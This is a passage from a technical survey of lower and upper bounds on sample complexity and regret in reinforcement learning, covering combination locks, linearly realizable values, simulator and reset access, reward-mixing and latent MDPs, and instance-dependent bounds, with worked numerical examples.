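When revealing the state requires particular actions, regret also grows faster. In the environment above, an episode that uses the revealing action earns no reward. If an agent explores for n of its T episodes and then loses an average of order 1/√n per episode, its regret is of order n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). Chen, Wang and colleagues prove that regret of order T^(2/3) is unavoidable for every m ≥ 2, unless the agent accepts regret exponential in H. For a million episodes,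 T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the √T rate achievable in the single-step case.

### Many directions in few dimensions

Exponential bounds also arise when the agent sees its state but there are too many states to visit. To succeed, the agent must then generalise from some states to others. A common approach describes each state-action pair by d known features and assumes that its value is a weighted sum of them. This value is the expected total reward from taking the action and acting optimally afterwards. Only the d weights are unknown, so a number of samples polynomial in d might seem enough.

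The difficulty comes from how many nearly orthogonal vectors fit in d dimensions. At most d directions can be exactly orthogonal, but the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives about exp(γ²d/8) unit vectors whose pairwise inner products all lie between −γ and γ.

In a tree with two actions per state and 30 steps, suppose exactly one of the 2³⁰ paths gives a reward of 1. Each state-action at the last step has its own feature vector, nearly orthogonal to the others, and the weights are the vector of the rewarded state-action. The predicted value is then exactly 1 for that state-action and within γ of the true value, 0, for every other. For γ = 0.1, about 16,600 features are enough. The same method works at the earlier steps, so all values are approximately linear in the features. The agent must still search among about a billion paths, because a path without reward rules out only itself.

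*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that the number of episodes can grow exponentially with H once the approximation error is of order √(H/d). The formula for the number of vectors gives the same threshold, because 2^H vectors require d to be of order H/γ². The result holds even if the agent can start from any state and knows every transition, so that only the reward is unknown. The paper also proves an exponential lower bound for environments in which a linear rule predicts the best action perfectly.

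### Exactly linear values and the suboptimality gap

Du and colleagues left open whether exactly linear values are enough for efficient learning. Wen and Van Roy had shown in 2013 that they are enough in deterministic environments. Weisz and colleagues (2020) proved that they are not enough in general, even with a generative model. Their environment has exponentially many actions, and at the final stage the best action is better than the others by an exponentially small amount.

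Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, ask whether this small difference causes the difficulty. Their construction keeps the suboptimality gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, above a constant.

1. Take m nearly orthogonal vectors with γ = ¼. Each vector v_i belongs to both a state i and an action i.
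2. In state i, an ordinary action j leads to state j with probability p = v_i·v_j + ½, and otherwise ends the episode. It costs p/2. Since the inner product lies between −¼ and ¼, p lies between ¼ and ¾.
3. One special action k is the best in every state. In state i it pays v_i·v_k + ½ and ends the episode.
4. The value of an ordinary action j is therefore p(v_j·v_k + ½) − p/2 = p(v_j·v_k). The cost cancels the constant ½, so the value is exactly linear in the known feature vector pv_j, with v_k as the unknown weights.

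The special action is worth at least ¼ and an ordinary one is worth at most 3/16, so the gap is at least 1/16. Before the last step, the agent learns about k only by taking the special action. At the last step, all rewards depend on k, but an episode reaches that step with probability at most (¾)^(H−1).

With d = 3,000 and H = 100, there are about 15 billion actions. An episode lasts at most four actions on average. After a million episodes in a reference environment without a special action, at least one action has a probability below 0.0003 of having been tried, and the agent's chance of ever having reached the last step is below 0.000001. In general, the number of episodes needed is exponential in the smaller of d and H.

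The gap helps if the agent has a generative model. In this environment, the agent could request rewards from the last step, where the reward equals the linear value, and find v_k from at most 3,000 well-chosen samples. More generally, a constant gap means that sufficiently accurate estimates identify the best action exactly, so a polynomial number of samples is enough. The problem still requires exponentially many samples if the agent has a generative model but there is no gap, or if there is a gap but the agent can only reach states by acting. Both of these lower bounds rely on exponentially many actions.

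### Simulators and resets

A generative model is one kind of additional access to an environment. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari compare several kinds in a lock where each hidden state draws observations at random from its own very large set. An observation determines the hidden state, so the lock is formally an MDP with visible states. But the agent does not know which observations belong to which state and almost never sees the same observation twice. After 1,000 episodes of 30 steps, the chance that any observation has repeated is below 3%.

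The agent must choose from a given class of policies, here the 2^H fixed sequences of H actions with two choices at each step. If it can only play episodes from the start, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with H.

A generative model does not help if good observations are sufficiently rare. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari use 2^(2H) observations at each step after the first, and assign 2^H of them to the good state and the rest to the bad state. With H = 30, an observation picked at random has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being good, so the agent cannot use the generative model to skip the first part of the lock. A local simulator, which lets the agent return to any state it has already seen, is weaker than a generative model, so it doesn't help either.

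These results apply to agents that know only a class of policies. An agent with a local simulator and a class of value functions containing the correct one can succeed with a polynomial number of samples in environments like this one, but the number of samples grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. In the lock, the number of possible value functions is doubly exponential in H, so its logarithm is exponential in H.

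A different kind of access lets the agent start from a random observation at any step. If a large share of these observations belong to the good state, the agent could test the last few actions without knowing the first ones. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari prevent this by adding distractor states, which the agent cannot reach from the normal start. A random observation belongs to the good state with probability ¼, to a distractor with probability ¼ and to the bad state with probability ½.

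The right actions lead from distractor to distractor just as they lead from good state to good state, but the final rewards are opposite. In the last good state the right action pays 1 and the wrong one 0, while in the last distractor the wrong action pays 1 and the right one 0. The bad state pays 1 with probability ½. An agent that starts from a random observation and plays the right actions to the end therefore receives 1 with probability

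¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ½.

If the agent changes only the last action, the first two rewards swap and the total remains ½. If it makes an earlier mistake, it ends in the bad state and again receives 1 with probability ½. The reward therefore has the same distribution whatever sequence of actions the agent plays.

The proof divides the environments into two groups, according to whether the right last action is 0 or 1, and draws one at random from each group. Any sequence the agent returns is wrong for one group. The total variation distance between the two histories then grows item by item:

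1. **Observations.** The assignment of observations to hidden states is random, so a new observation is almost uniformly distributed in both groups. In episode t it adds at most order t/2^H to the distance.
2. **Rewards after a random start.** These are almost fair coin flips in both groups, because of the distractors.
3. **Rewards after a normal start.** These are also fair coin flips unless the agent plays the first H − 1 right actions. By induction, as long as it has not done so, nearly all sequences remain almost equally likely, so its chance of doing so in the next episode remains exponentially small.

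After T episodes the total is at most T⁴H/2^(H−10). The bound is exponential in H but has weak constants. With H = 30 it stays below 1 for only 13 episodes, and with H = 100 it stays below 1 for about 1.9 million episodes.

This construction requires that no policy in the class be optimal in every state, because the best last action differs between the good state and the distractor. It is an open question whether random starts are enough when the class does contain such a policy.

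Combining random starts with a local simulator removes the exponential bound. The agent can return to the same final observation and try both actions repeatedly. One action always yields a reward in the good state, the other always yields a reward in a distractor, and each yields a reward half the time in the bad state. So the agent can group the final observations by hidden state, use these groups to do the same for the observations one step earlier, and continue back to the start. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari turn this idea into an algorithm for environments in which a few hidden states determine everything except the random choice of observation.

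| Access to the environment | Episodes needed when the agent knows only a policy class |
|---|---|
| Normal episodes | Exponential |
| Return to any state already seen | Exponential |
| Any state-action on request | Exponential |
| Random starts that cover all states | Exponential if no policy in the class is optimal everywhere, otherwise unknown |
| Random starts and return to states already seen | Polynomial, if there are few hidden states |

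The last row also requires that no transition makes an observation much more likely than it is under the random starts. In the lock with distractors, no transition makes an observation more than four times as likely as it is under those starts, so the algorithm solves this environment even though random starts alone are not enough.

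## Counting distinguishable state-actions: the role of the threshold

An agent may also have to work out which of several environments it is in. The environment stays fixed for a whole episode, whereas the hidden state in the combination lock could change with every action. Some state-actions reveal a lot about which environment the agent is in, and others reveal almost nothing. Proofs about such agents often use a distinguishability threshold, counting only visits to state-actions where the environments differ by at least that much.

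### Recognising the environment

Nguyen and Mehta (2023), in *Adversarial Online Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that plays K episodes. Before each episode, an adversary picks one of M environments without telling the agent which. The environments have the same states, actions and rewards but different transition probabilities. For example, a medical system might see patients with unknown variants of a virus, in an arbitrary order. Data from earlier patients help only if the system knows which of them had the same variant.

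For two environments, the λ-distinguishing set contains every state-action at which their transition distributions are at least λ apart. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. A collection of environments is λ-separable if every two of them have a non-empty λ-distinguishing set.

A λ-distinguishing set for the whole collection must contain at least one distinguishable state-action for each pair of environments. Choosing one per pair gives a set of at most M(M − 1)/2 state-actions for M environments. For four environments, six state-actions are enough, even if there are thousands in all.

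Earlier work by Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) required every state-action to be distinguishable. Under λ-separability, the agent may have to reach a particular state-action to identify its environment, so Nguyen and Mehta assume that every environment has a diameter of at most D. Without this assumption, the adversary could start the agent in a region from which it can never reach a distinguishable state-action, and a large λ would not help.

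### The doubled two-state environment

The proof of the lower bound uses an environment that joins two copies of Jaksch and colleagues' two-state environment at state 0. The right side leads to state 1, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and the left side leads to state 2, which gives no reward. From either state, the agent returns to state 0 with probability 4/D per step.

State 0 has SA/12 actions that lead left and SA/12 that lead right, numbered in the same way on both sides. In environment i, action i is special on both sides:

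- **On the left**, it succeeds with probability ½ + λ/2, and all other actions succeed with probability ½.
- **On the right**, it succeeds slightly more often than the others, which succeed with probability 4/D. The advantage is √(SA/(3HD))/20, where H is the length of an episode.

Suppose S = 24, A = 20, D = 40, H = 100,000 and λ = 0.2, which gives 40 environments. The special action succeeds with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5 on the left, and 0.1003 instead of 0.1 on the right. A sample from the left adds 0.0204 to the divergence, about 37,000 times as much as a sample from the right. An agent learns almost nothing about i even if it spends the whole episode on the right, so it has to identify the environment from samples on the left, where it earns no reward.

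Past episodes don't help the agent identify the current environment. The proof allows it to know all 40 environments in full, so it lacks only the number i for the current episode.

Nguyen and Mehta state that with fewer than SA/(180λ²) samples (67 in the example), any identification method fails with probability at least ½ in at least one environment. Their proof establishes only SA/(480λ²), or 25 samples, because it relies on finding an environment whose special action the agent rarely tries on either side. The stated bound is still correct, because averaging over all environments, as Auer and colleagues do for bandits, shows that an agent with SA/(180λ²) samples has an average success probability below 0.18 for all values of S, A, D and λ that the lemma covers.

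Comparing yes-or-no answers gives a much higher figure. To be right half the time on average, the agent needs at least 1,126 samples from the left side.

Nguyen and Mehta build an environment with S states by connecting S/3 copies with a tree, as Jaksch and colleagues did with the original environment.

### Why the cost is 1/λ²

An attempt to go left succeeds about half the time, and the agent then needs D/4 steps on average to return. In the example, each sample takes about 6 steps, so 1,126 samples take about 6,800 steps. The best policy earns about ½ unit of reward per step on the right side, so the agent loses about 3,400 units to identification in every episode. In general, the loss over K episodes is of order KDSA/λ².

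In bandits, the regret from finding the best of a few arms usually grows only like 1/gap, because a smaller gap also reduces the regret from each wrong pull. In the doubled environment, halving λ quadruples the number of samples needed. Each sample still loses about 3 units, because the left side gives no reward whatever λ is, so the regret quadruples too.

The regret bound covers only algorithms that first identify the environment and then act on the result. An agent could instead stay on the right side and pick any action there. In the example, this loses 0.0008 per step, or 79 over the episode, far less than the 3,400 lost by identifying the environment. The construction makes the advantage on the right smaller when episodes are longer, so the loss from ignoring it grows only as √H. This loss reaches 3,400 when episodes last about 180 million steps.

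So the regret bound cannot hold for every algorithm when episodes are short. Nguyen and Mehta leave open whether it does in general.

### A cut-off for sorting episodes

Their own algorithm, AOMultiRL, starts every episode by estimating the transition distributions at a distinguishing set to within λ/8. It then compares these estimates with those from earlier episodes. Estimates from the same environment differ by at most λ/4 at every state-action in the set, while estimates from different environments differ by at least 3λ/4 at one or more of them. The algorithm uses 3λ/4 as its cut-off, but any value between λ/4 and 3λ/4 would also work.

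If the agent does not know a distinguishing set, it can first test all SA state-actions. Once it has seen every environment, it can pick one state-action for each pair of environments. Because the estimates contain errors, Nguyen and Mehta guarantee only that these state-actions are λ/2-distinguishing, and they lower the cut-off to λ/4. In return, M² replaces SA in the bound on the exploration needed for identification.

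The total regret of AOMultiRL matches the lower bound in its dependence on K and λ. But identification can take up most of an episode. In an experiment with four environments on a 4 × 4 grid, it took about 80,000 steps per episode, and the learning phase took 200. Nguyen and Mehta compared only the rewards from the learning phase. By that measure, the agent that grouped its episodes began to outperform one that started afresh each time after about 30 episodes.

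### Two hidden reward rules

A task can also be hard to recognise because no single observation carries any information about it. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs*, study episodes with known states and fixed transition probabilities, but with two possible reward rules. At the start of each episode the environment picks one of the rules with probability ½ and doesn't reveal it. Every reward is 0 or 1. At a state-action x, the probability of a 1 is p₁(x) under one rule and p₂(x) under the other. Half the difference is

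Δ(x) = ½ |p₁(x) − p₂(x)|.

Suppose that Δ is 0.2 at two places, x and y. One rule gives a 1 with probability 0.7 at both places, and the other with probability 0.3 at both. An agent that visits only x in each episode sees a 1 with probability ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.5, as it would with a fair coin. The same is true of an agent that visits only y, so no number of such episodes can show that there are two rules.

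If the agent visits both places in the same episode, the two rewards agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 under either rule. If the rules did not differ, the rewards would agree with probability 0.5. An episode that visits both places therefore adds 0.0130 to the divergence from the environment with fair coins, while an episode that visits only one of them, once, adds nothing. In general, the rewards at x and y agree with probability ½ + 2Δ(x)Δ(y) if the same rule is better at both places, and ½ − 2Δ(x)Δ(y) if not.

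This is why the sum over visits to single state-actions no longer works. One must instead count pairs of visits in the same episode.

### A lower bound with the square of SA

Kwon and colleagues turn this into a lower bound using two-step episodes. In the reference environment, all rewards are fair coin flips. In each alternative environment, one action at the first step gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + Δ under the first rule and ½ − Δ under the second. At the second step, one special action follows the same pattern, another follows the opposite pattern, and the reward for every other action is a fair coin flip.

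The best policy takes the special first action and uses its reward as a hint about the rule. If the reward is 1, the policy next takes the second action with the same pattern, and if it is 0, the second action with the opposite pattern. The second reward is then 1 with probability ½ + 2Δ². With Δ = √ε, this policy earns 1 + 2ε in total, while a policy that never combines the special actions earns 1. For ε = 0.04, Δ is 0.2 and the totals are 1.08 and 1.

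The rest resembles the tree of Domingues and colleagues. We can make the count exact by grouping the second actions into A/2 fixed pairs and letting only these pairs be special.

1. There are A²/2 combinations of a first action and a second pair, each with its own alternative environment. An episode tests exactly one combination.
2. The first reward is a fair coin in every environment as long as the rule is unknown. The probability that a policy makes a given combination is therefore the same in all of them. As in the tree, a policy that loses less than ε must make the special combination with probability above ½.
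3. Each test of the special combination adds ½ log(1/(1 − 16ε²)), or about 8ε², to the divergence.
4. Summing over the combinations gives a lower bound of about A² log(1/δ)/(16ε²) episodes for small δ.

For A = 20, ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, the agent needs at least about 45,500 episodes. If the environment revealed the rule after each episode, the agent could test first and second actions separately, and the corresponding bound for finding the first action would be about 608 episodes.

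Kwon and colleagues get the factor S² from an earlier argument that turns extra states into extra actions. One way to do this is to arrange the states in a tree, where the agent walks to a leaf and acts there, once for each of the two rewards. There are then on the order of SA options for each of the two choices, so the lower bound becomes S²A²/ε². With 100 states and 10 actions, the agent has on the order of a million combinations to check instead of a thousand.

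### What pairs of visits determine

Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm showing that S²A² is also enough, apart from the dependence on ε and the episode length. It explores until it has seen most reachable pairs of state-actions often enough, builds a model of both reward rules and plans in that model. For each pair (x, y), it estimates the average product of the two rewards. Subtracting the product of the two average rewards leaves Δ(x)Δ(y), whose sign shows whether the same rule gives the higher average reward at both state-actions.

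In the example, the average product is ½(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.29 and the product of the averages is 0.25, which leaves 0.04. This number alone doesn't determine the differences, which could be 0.2 and 0.2, or 0.4 and 0.1.

A third place z resolves the ambiguity, because

Δ(x)² = Δ(x)Δ(y) × Δ(x)Δ(z) / (Δ(y)Δ(z)).

If the three products are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.04, in this order, then Δ(x) = 0.2, Δ(y) = 0.1 and Δ(z) = 0.4. The algorithm solves for all the differences at once by taking logarithms, which turn the products into sums, and finding values that fit every estimated product within its margin of error. A separate calculation gives the signs. Swapping the names of the two rules changes nothing, since both are equally likely.

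The agent may be unable to visit some pairs in the same episode, and then it cannot estimate their product. The recovered model can therefore be wrong about the individual rules. It only has to predict complete episodes well, because a policy's values in two environments differ by at most H times the distance between its trajectory distributions (a trajectory is the history of one episode).

### Sorting trajectories by how well they were explored

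The proof bounds this distance by dividing trajectories into levels. Level 0 has an error size of e₀ = ε/H², and the error size doubles at each further level. The distinguishability threshold at level l is

τ_l = max(Δ_min, e_l),

where Δ_min is the smallest non-zero difference between the rules. A trajectory belongs to the lowest level at which the agent has explored every pair of its state-actions at least n_l times, with n_l of order 1/(τ_l² e_l²), up to a logarithmic factor. The least explored pair thus decides the level.

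This number of visits comes from the division in the formula for Δ(x). Recovering a difference to within e_l may require dividing by another difference as small as τ_l, so the products must be accurate to about τ_l e_l, which takes on the order of 1/(τ_l e_l)² observations. The table gives some of the levels for H = 10, ε = 0.1 and Δ_min = 0.05, without constants and logarithms.

| Error size e_l | Threshold τ_l | Visits needed for every pair |
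|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 400 million |
| 0.008 | 0.05 | 6.25 million |
| 0.064 | 0.064 | 59,600 |
| 0.512 | 0.512 | 15 |

Trajectories at a high level can have large errors, but they include pairs that the agent has rarely explored because they are hard to reach. Kwon and colleagues prove that the trajectories of level l contribute at most order He_l to the distance, multiplied by the highest probability that any policy produces such a trajectory. They also prove that, after enough exploration, this probability is at most of order Hε₁/(τ_l e_l), where ε₁ is the accuracy at which the agent stops exploring. The error size e_l cancels in the product, which leaves H²ε₁/τ_l. With ε₁ of order ετ₀/H³, up to a logarithm, the levels together contribute at most order ε/H to the distance and ε to the value.

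Kwon and colleagues must still prove that trajectories of level l contribute at most order He_l. They count the steps in a trajectory at which Δ is at least τ_l, with repeat visits counted separately.

### Trajectories with three or more distinguishable steps

With three distinguishable steps, the products determine each difference separately. Every difference except the largest is accurate to within e_l/2. The error in the largest is at most e_l/2 times the ratio of the largest difference to the second largest.

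For example, suppose the differences are 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05, and the product of the two small ones is estimated as 0.0026 instead of 0.0025. The formula then gives 0.051 for each small difference, an error of 0.001, and 0.392 for the large one, an error of 0.008.

Once three differences are known, their products with the differences at the remaining steps of the trajectory determine those remaining differences to within 3e_l. If every reward probability in a set of trajectories is accurate to within some error, backward induction over the history shows that the trajectory probabilities differ in total by at most H times that error times the highest probability of reaching the set.

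This leaves the step with the largest difference, whose error may be too big for the induction. But a difference between the rules affects what the agent sees only in combination with a difference at another step, just as Δ = 0.2 at a single place looked like a fair coin. The error at the largest step therefore matters only when multiplied by another difference, and the second largest difference is exactly what the error bound divides by. To use this, Kwon and colleagues introduce an auxiliary product in which all other steps have their average reward. In that product the error cancels completely between the two rules. They then restore the other differences one step at a time, and each step adds an error of order e_l. (They revised the appendix after a reader pointed out errors in it.)

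### Trajectories with at most two distinguishable steps

With only two distinguishable steps, the individual differences may remain unknown, but they aren't needed to predict the rewards. Suppose the true differences are 0.2 and 0.2, and the model has 0.4 and 0.1. In both cases, the rewards agree with probability 0.58. The model therefore gives every outcome of these two visits the right probability, even though it has both reward rules wrong.

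The proof must show that small differences elsewhere in the trajectory do not invalidate this. To do so, it replaces the true environment and the estimated model with two comparison models.

1. In each comparison model, both rules have the same average reward wherever their difference is below 2e_l. All reward probabilities also move slightly towards ½, so that none is too close to 0 or 1. These changes alter each probability by at most order e_l, so by the induction above they add at most order He_l.
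2. In a trajectory of this kind, at most two steps still have a difference in either comparison model. The estimated products rule out additional ones.
3. The proof then removes rewards from the end of the history one at a time. If two distinguishable steps have already occurred, or if the current step is not distinguishable, the next reward has the same distribution in both comparison models.
4. If the current step is the second distinguishable one, the reward depends on what the agent saw at the first. The two models' predictions then differ by at most order e_l divided by the probability of that earlier reward. Averaging over the earlier reward multiplies by the same probability, so the division disappears.

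Both cases give the required bound of order He_l. The resulting number of episodes is, up to logarithms, of order

H⁶S²A(H + A) / (ε² × max(Δ_min, ε/H²)²).

When A is at least H, this matches the lower bound in S and A. The dependence on ε is 1/ε² if Δ_min is a constant but 1/ε⁴ if it is very small. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether 1/ε² is achievable in all cases.

### One distance, two uses

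This long calculation is part of the proof of the upper bound. The proof of the S²A²/ε² lower bound requires only the two-step environments and the KL divergence of one combination, but both proofs rely on trajectories having similar distributions in two environments.

In a lower bound, either environment could be the real one, and the distance is measured on the histories of one particular agent over all its episodes. In the upper bound, one environment is real and the other is the agent's model of it. The distance is measured on a single episode but must be small for every policy, so that the best policy in the model is also nearly the best in the real environment.

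The same inequality limits both. In the example with Δ = 0.2, the four possible outcomes of an episode with the special combination have probabilities 0.29, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.29 instead of 0.25 each. The total variation distance and the difference in value are both 0.08. A prover cannot make the episodes more alike than this without shrinking the difference in value. If the distance between a model's episodes and those of the true environment is much smaller than the tolerated loss, it does not matter that the agent cannot tell the two apart.

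### Setting the threshold too high or too low

If the threshold is too high, the algorithm discards small differences that matter when combined over several steps. If the rules differ by Δ = 0.05 at two steps, using the difference gains only 2Δ² = 0.005. But if an episode has ten steps, and at each step the agent can choose between two actions with opposite patterns and Δ = 0.05, the agent becomes more certain of the rule as rewards come in and gains 0.077 on average by acting on its best guess. An algorithm that treats differences of 0.05 as zero would lose this gain, so it could not guarantee a policy within 0.05 of the best. In the worst case, the proof allows for an error of order H² times the threshold, which is why the levels start at ε/H².

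A threshold that is too low wastes samples. In the first row of the table, the threshold is 0.05 because the agent knows that every non-zero difference is at least that large. If differences of 0.001 were possible, the agent would need a trillion visits to each pair, 2,500 times as many.

The same choice arises when an agent has to recognise its environment. If the λ in AOMultiRL is larger than the true separation, the algorithm may treat two environments as one and mix their data. If λ is half as large as it could be, identification takes four times as long.

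Lower bounds based on KL divergence need no threshold, because they weight each visit by the evidence it provides. For example, 1,000 flips of a coin whose heads probability is 0.5 in one environment and 0.51 in the other add 0.200 to the divergence, while 10 flips of a coin with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 add 0.204. A proof that counts only differences of at least 0.05 would miss about half of this evidence. A proof that uses a threshold must therefore bound the contribution of all the smaller differences separately.

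### More than two reward rules

With more rules, even pairs of visits to different places may carry no information. Suppose there are four equally likely rules and three places, and each rule sets the probability of a reward of 1 at each place to 0.7 or 0.3. One rule sets all three probabilities to 0.7, and each of the others sets a different one to 0.7 and the remaining two to 0.3. For any two places, the four rules cover all four combinations of 0.7 and 0.3, so the two rewards look like independent fair coin flips. A pattern appears only in all three rewards together, where the number of 1s is odd with probability 0.532 instead of 0.5.

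An agent then has to check on the order of S³A³ combinations, by the same argument as for two rules. Each doubling of the number of rules can add one more visit to the pattern, and so another factor of SA to this count.

Kwon and colleagues suggest estimating products of three or more rewards for such problems, as in existing methods for separating mixtures of distributions. They expect the main difficulty to be that some combinations are much harder to reach than others. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (2022) extends efficient learning to a small number of rules.

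### When the transitions are hidden too

In a latent MDP, the environment picks one of L possible MDPs at the start of each episode, and that MDP sets the transition probabilities and rewards. The agent sees its state but not which MDP it is in, and looks for the policy that is best on average. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) report in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* that earlier work showed the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with L. Even an agent that knows all L MDPs may be unable to compute the best policy in a reasonable time, because that problem is PSPACE-hard.

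Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues study the case in which any two of the MDPs differ by at least σ in total variation distance at every state-action. Every step then gives the agent information about the hidden MDP, so it doesn't need to search for distinguishable state-actions. The agent can learn in a polynomial number of episodes if the episode length H is at least of order log(LS/(εσ))/σ², but in general it cannot if H is below order log(L/ε)/σ².

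Longer episodes help here, although they usually make exploration harder. The overlap of two history distributions, the sum of √(PQ), is multiplied by at most exp(−σ²/2) at each step. If an agent knows the L candidate MDPs, its chance of mistaking another one for the true one after h steps is therefore at most L exp(−σ²(h − 1)/2). With L = 10 and σ = 0.2, this falls below 0.1 after about 230 steps. If the episode is much longer than that, the agent can identify its MDP and then act almost as if it had known it from the start.

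For the lower bound, Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues start from a latent MDP that is known to require exponentially many episodes and turn it into a separated one. They replace each of its MDPs with many copies that also emit a random symbol at every step. Any two copies draw their symbols from distributions at least σ apart, so the new MDPs are separated. But they choose these distributions so that, in short episodes, the sequence of symbols averaged over the copies looks almost the same for every original MDP. The agent therefore learns little about the original MDP from the symbols, and the problem remains as hard as before.

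The table compares the episode lengths for 10 MDPs, 10 states, 5 actions, ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, without constants.

| Result | Episode length H |
|---|---|
| Necessary (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues) | 115 |
| Sufficient (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues) | 213 |
| Sufficient, by earlier work from 2021 | 97,000 |

Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues show that if the agent can always identify the MDP with certainty from N steps, then episodes of 2N steps are long enough for efficient learning, and that this limit is sharp.

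## Finding the worst alternative by optimisation instead of by hand

In the constructions so far, the prover fixed the horizon and the number of states and actions, then built the hardest environment of that size. That environment may look nothing like the task someone actually has. *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares two environments of equal size. In one, moves are deterministic and a single path earns far more than any other, so a few episodes should be enough to find it. In the other, all actions give the same reward, but an agent can't know this until it has accurately estimated the value of every policy. The worst-case bound of Domingues and colleagues is the same for both.

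Researchers have responded by replacing the hand-built alternative with an optimisation over all alternatives, either for one given environment or for a whole class.

### The alternatives to a given bandit

A lower bound on regret in a given environment needs a condition on the algorithm, because an agent that always plays the best policy for that environment has no regret there. The usual condition is consistency, which requires regret to grow more slowly than any positive power of T in every environment of the class. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, trace this approach to Lai and Robbins (1985).

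An alternative is confusing if it agrees with the given environment at every state-action pair that an optimal policy keeps using, but shares no optimal policy with it. An agent that only exploits never collects evidence against such an alternative. In a bandit with one best arm, the confusing alternatives leave that arm unchanged and raise another arm's mean reward above it.

As an example, three arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Lai and Robbins's bound follows from the fundamental inequality of Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz.

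1. Let Z be the share of rounds in which the agent pulls a worse arm k. In the given bandit, a consistent agent's average Z tends to 0.
2. In the alternative, arm k is the best, so a consistent agent may spend only a tiny share of rounds on other arms. For large T this share is below T^(−0.99), and the same is true for any exponent above −1.
3. The divergence between a coin with heads probability near 0 and one with heads probability 1 − T^(−0.99) is close to 0.99 log T. The expected number of pulls of arm k, times the divergence per pull, must therefore be at least about log T.
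4. The alternative that is hardest to rule out raises arm k only just above 0.6. The divergence per pull is then kl(0.5, 0.6) = 0.0204 for the second arm and kl(0.3, 0.6) = 0.184 for the third.

The agent must pull the second arm about 49 log T times and the third about 5.4 log T times. Multiplying by the losses of 0.1 and 0.3 per pull gives a regret of at least 6.5 log T for large T, which is 75 for 100,000 rounds and 105 for 10 million. That hundredfold increase in T multiplies the worst-case rate √(KT) by ten. Lai and Robbins gave algorithms that achieve the constant in front of log T.

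### From arms to state-actions

The same idea for an MDP leads to an optimisation problem. Let w(s, a) be the number of visits to a state-action divided by log T, and let the gap of (s, a) be the value an agent loses by taking a in s once and acting optimally afterwards. The problem is to

minimise the sum of w(s, a) × gap(s, a),

subject to: the sum of w(s, a) × KL(s, a) is at least 1 for every confusing alternative.

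The minimum, multiplied by log T, is the lower bound on regret.

According to Boone and Maillard, Agrawal and colleagues first extended the bound of Lai and Robbins to MDPs in 1988, by treating every policy as an arm. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 9.8 million arms. Burnetas and Katehakis (1997) worked with the 50 state-action pairs instead. Both results require an ergodic environment, in which every policy keeps visiting every state. The agent then reaches each state often enough without trying, and only has to decide how often to take a worse action there. *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs* (Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2021) summarises the regret as roughly the sum of (log T)/gap over the state-action pairs.

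The two-state environment of Jaksch and colleagues is ergodic, so we can calculate its bound. Suppose state 0 has 40 actions. One leads to state 1 with probability 0.011, and the other 39 do so with probability 0.01. Each of the 39 has a gap of 0.048 and a divergence from its confusing alternative of 0.0000474 per visit. Together they give a lower bound on regret of about 39,200 log T.

For 10 million steps, this formula gives a bound of 631,000, but an agent that never takes the good action loses only 238,000. The theorem describes the limit of large T, and 10 million steps is too few for it to apply. For a billion steps, the formula gives 812,000 and the same agent loses 24 million. Bounds for a given environment are therefore precise in the long run, but unlike worst-case bounds, they can be wrong by any amount for a fixed number of steps.

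### Visits the agent can make

In an environment that isn't ergodic, exploring may require a detour. Suppose that at the start of each episode the agent can either take a safe reward of 0.6 or enter a room with a lever that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The agent knows everything except this probability. In the confusing alternatives, the probability is above 0.6.

All the information comes from pulling the lever, which has a gap of 0 because it is the only action in the room. If the optimisation could place visits anywhere, it would put them all on the lever and return a lower bound of 0. The agent incurs the loss of 0.1 earlier, when it gives up the safe reward.

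Tirinzoni and colleagues add the missing constraint for episodes of fixed length. The number of visits to a state at one stage must equal the number of arrivals from the previous stage. Equivalently, some mixture of policies must produce the visits. In the example, each pull of the lever now requires one entry into the room, so the bound rises from 0 to 4.9 log K for K episodes.

Under this constraint, a small gap can also be harmless. Suppose the room has a second lever that pays with probability 0.499. Its gap is 0.001, so it would add 1,000 log K to a sum of inverse gaps. But the agent only needs to establish that neither lever pays more than 0.6, not which lever is better, so the optimised bound is about 9.75 log K. Tirinzoni and colleagues prove that in some environments the smallest gap does not affect the bound, and that an existing kind of optimistic algorithm benefits from this.

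Sums of inverse gaps can also greatly underestimate regret. Xu and colleagues (2021) built an environment in which every consistent algorithm has a regret of order SA log K divided by the smallest gap. Tirinzoni and colleagues note that this is exponentially larger in S than the sum of inverse gaps. Many states in this environment have several optimal actions, which have a gap of 0 and so add nothing to the sum.

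Their theorem assumes that all optimal policies visit the states with the same probabilities. The constant in the bound also depends on what is guaranteed about the algorithm. If the only guarantee is regret of order √K in every environment, the bound is half as large as for a consistent algorithm.

### Finding a near-optimal policy in a given environment

An agent that wants to return a good policy, rather than earn reward while learning, must rule out every environment in which its chosen policy π is more than ε below the best. *Towards Instance-Optimality* looks for the closest such environment with the same transitions but different average rewards. When rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, this leads to a requirement of about

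2 log(1/δ) × [sum of (ρ_π − ρ_π′)²/ρ] / (V_π + ε − V_π′)²

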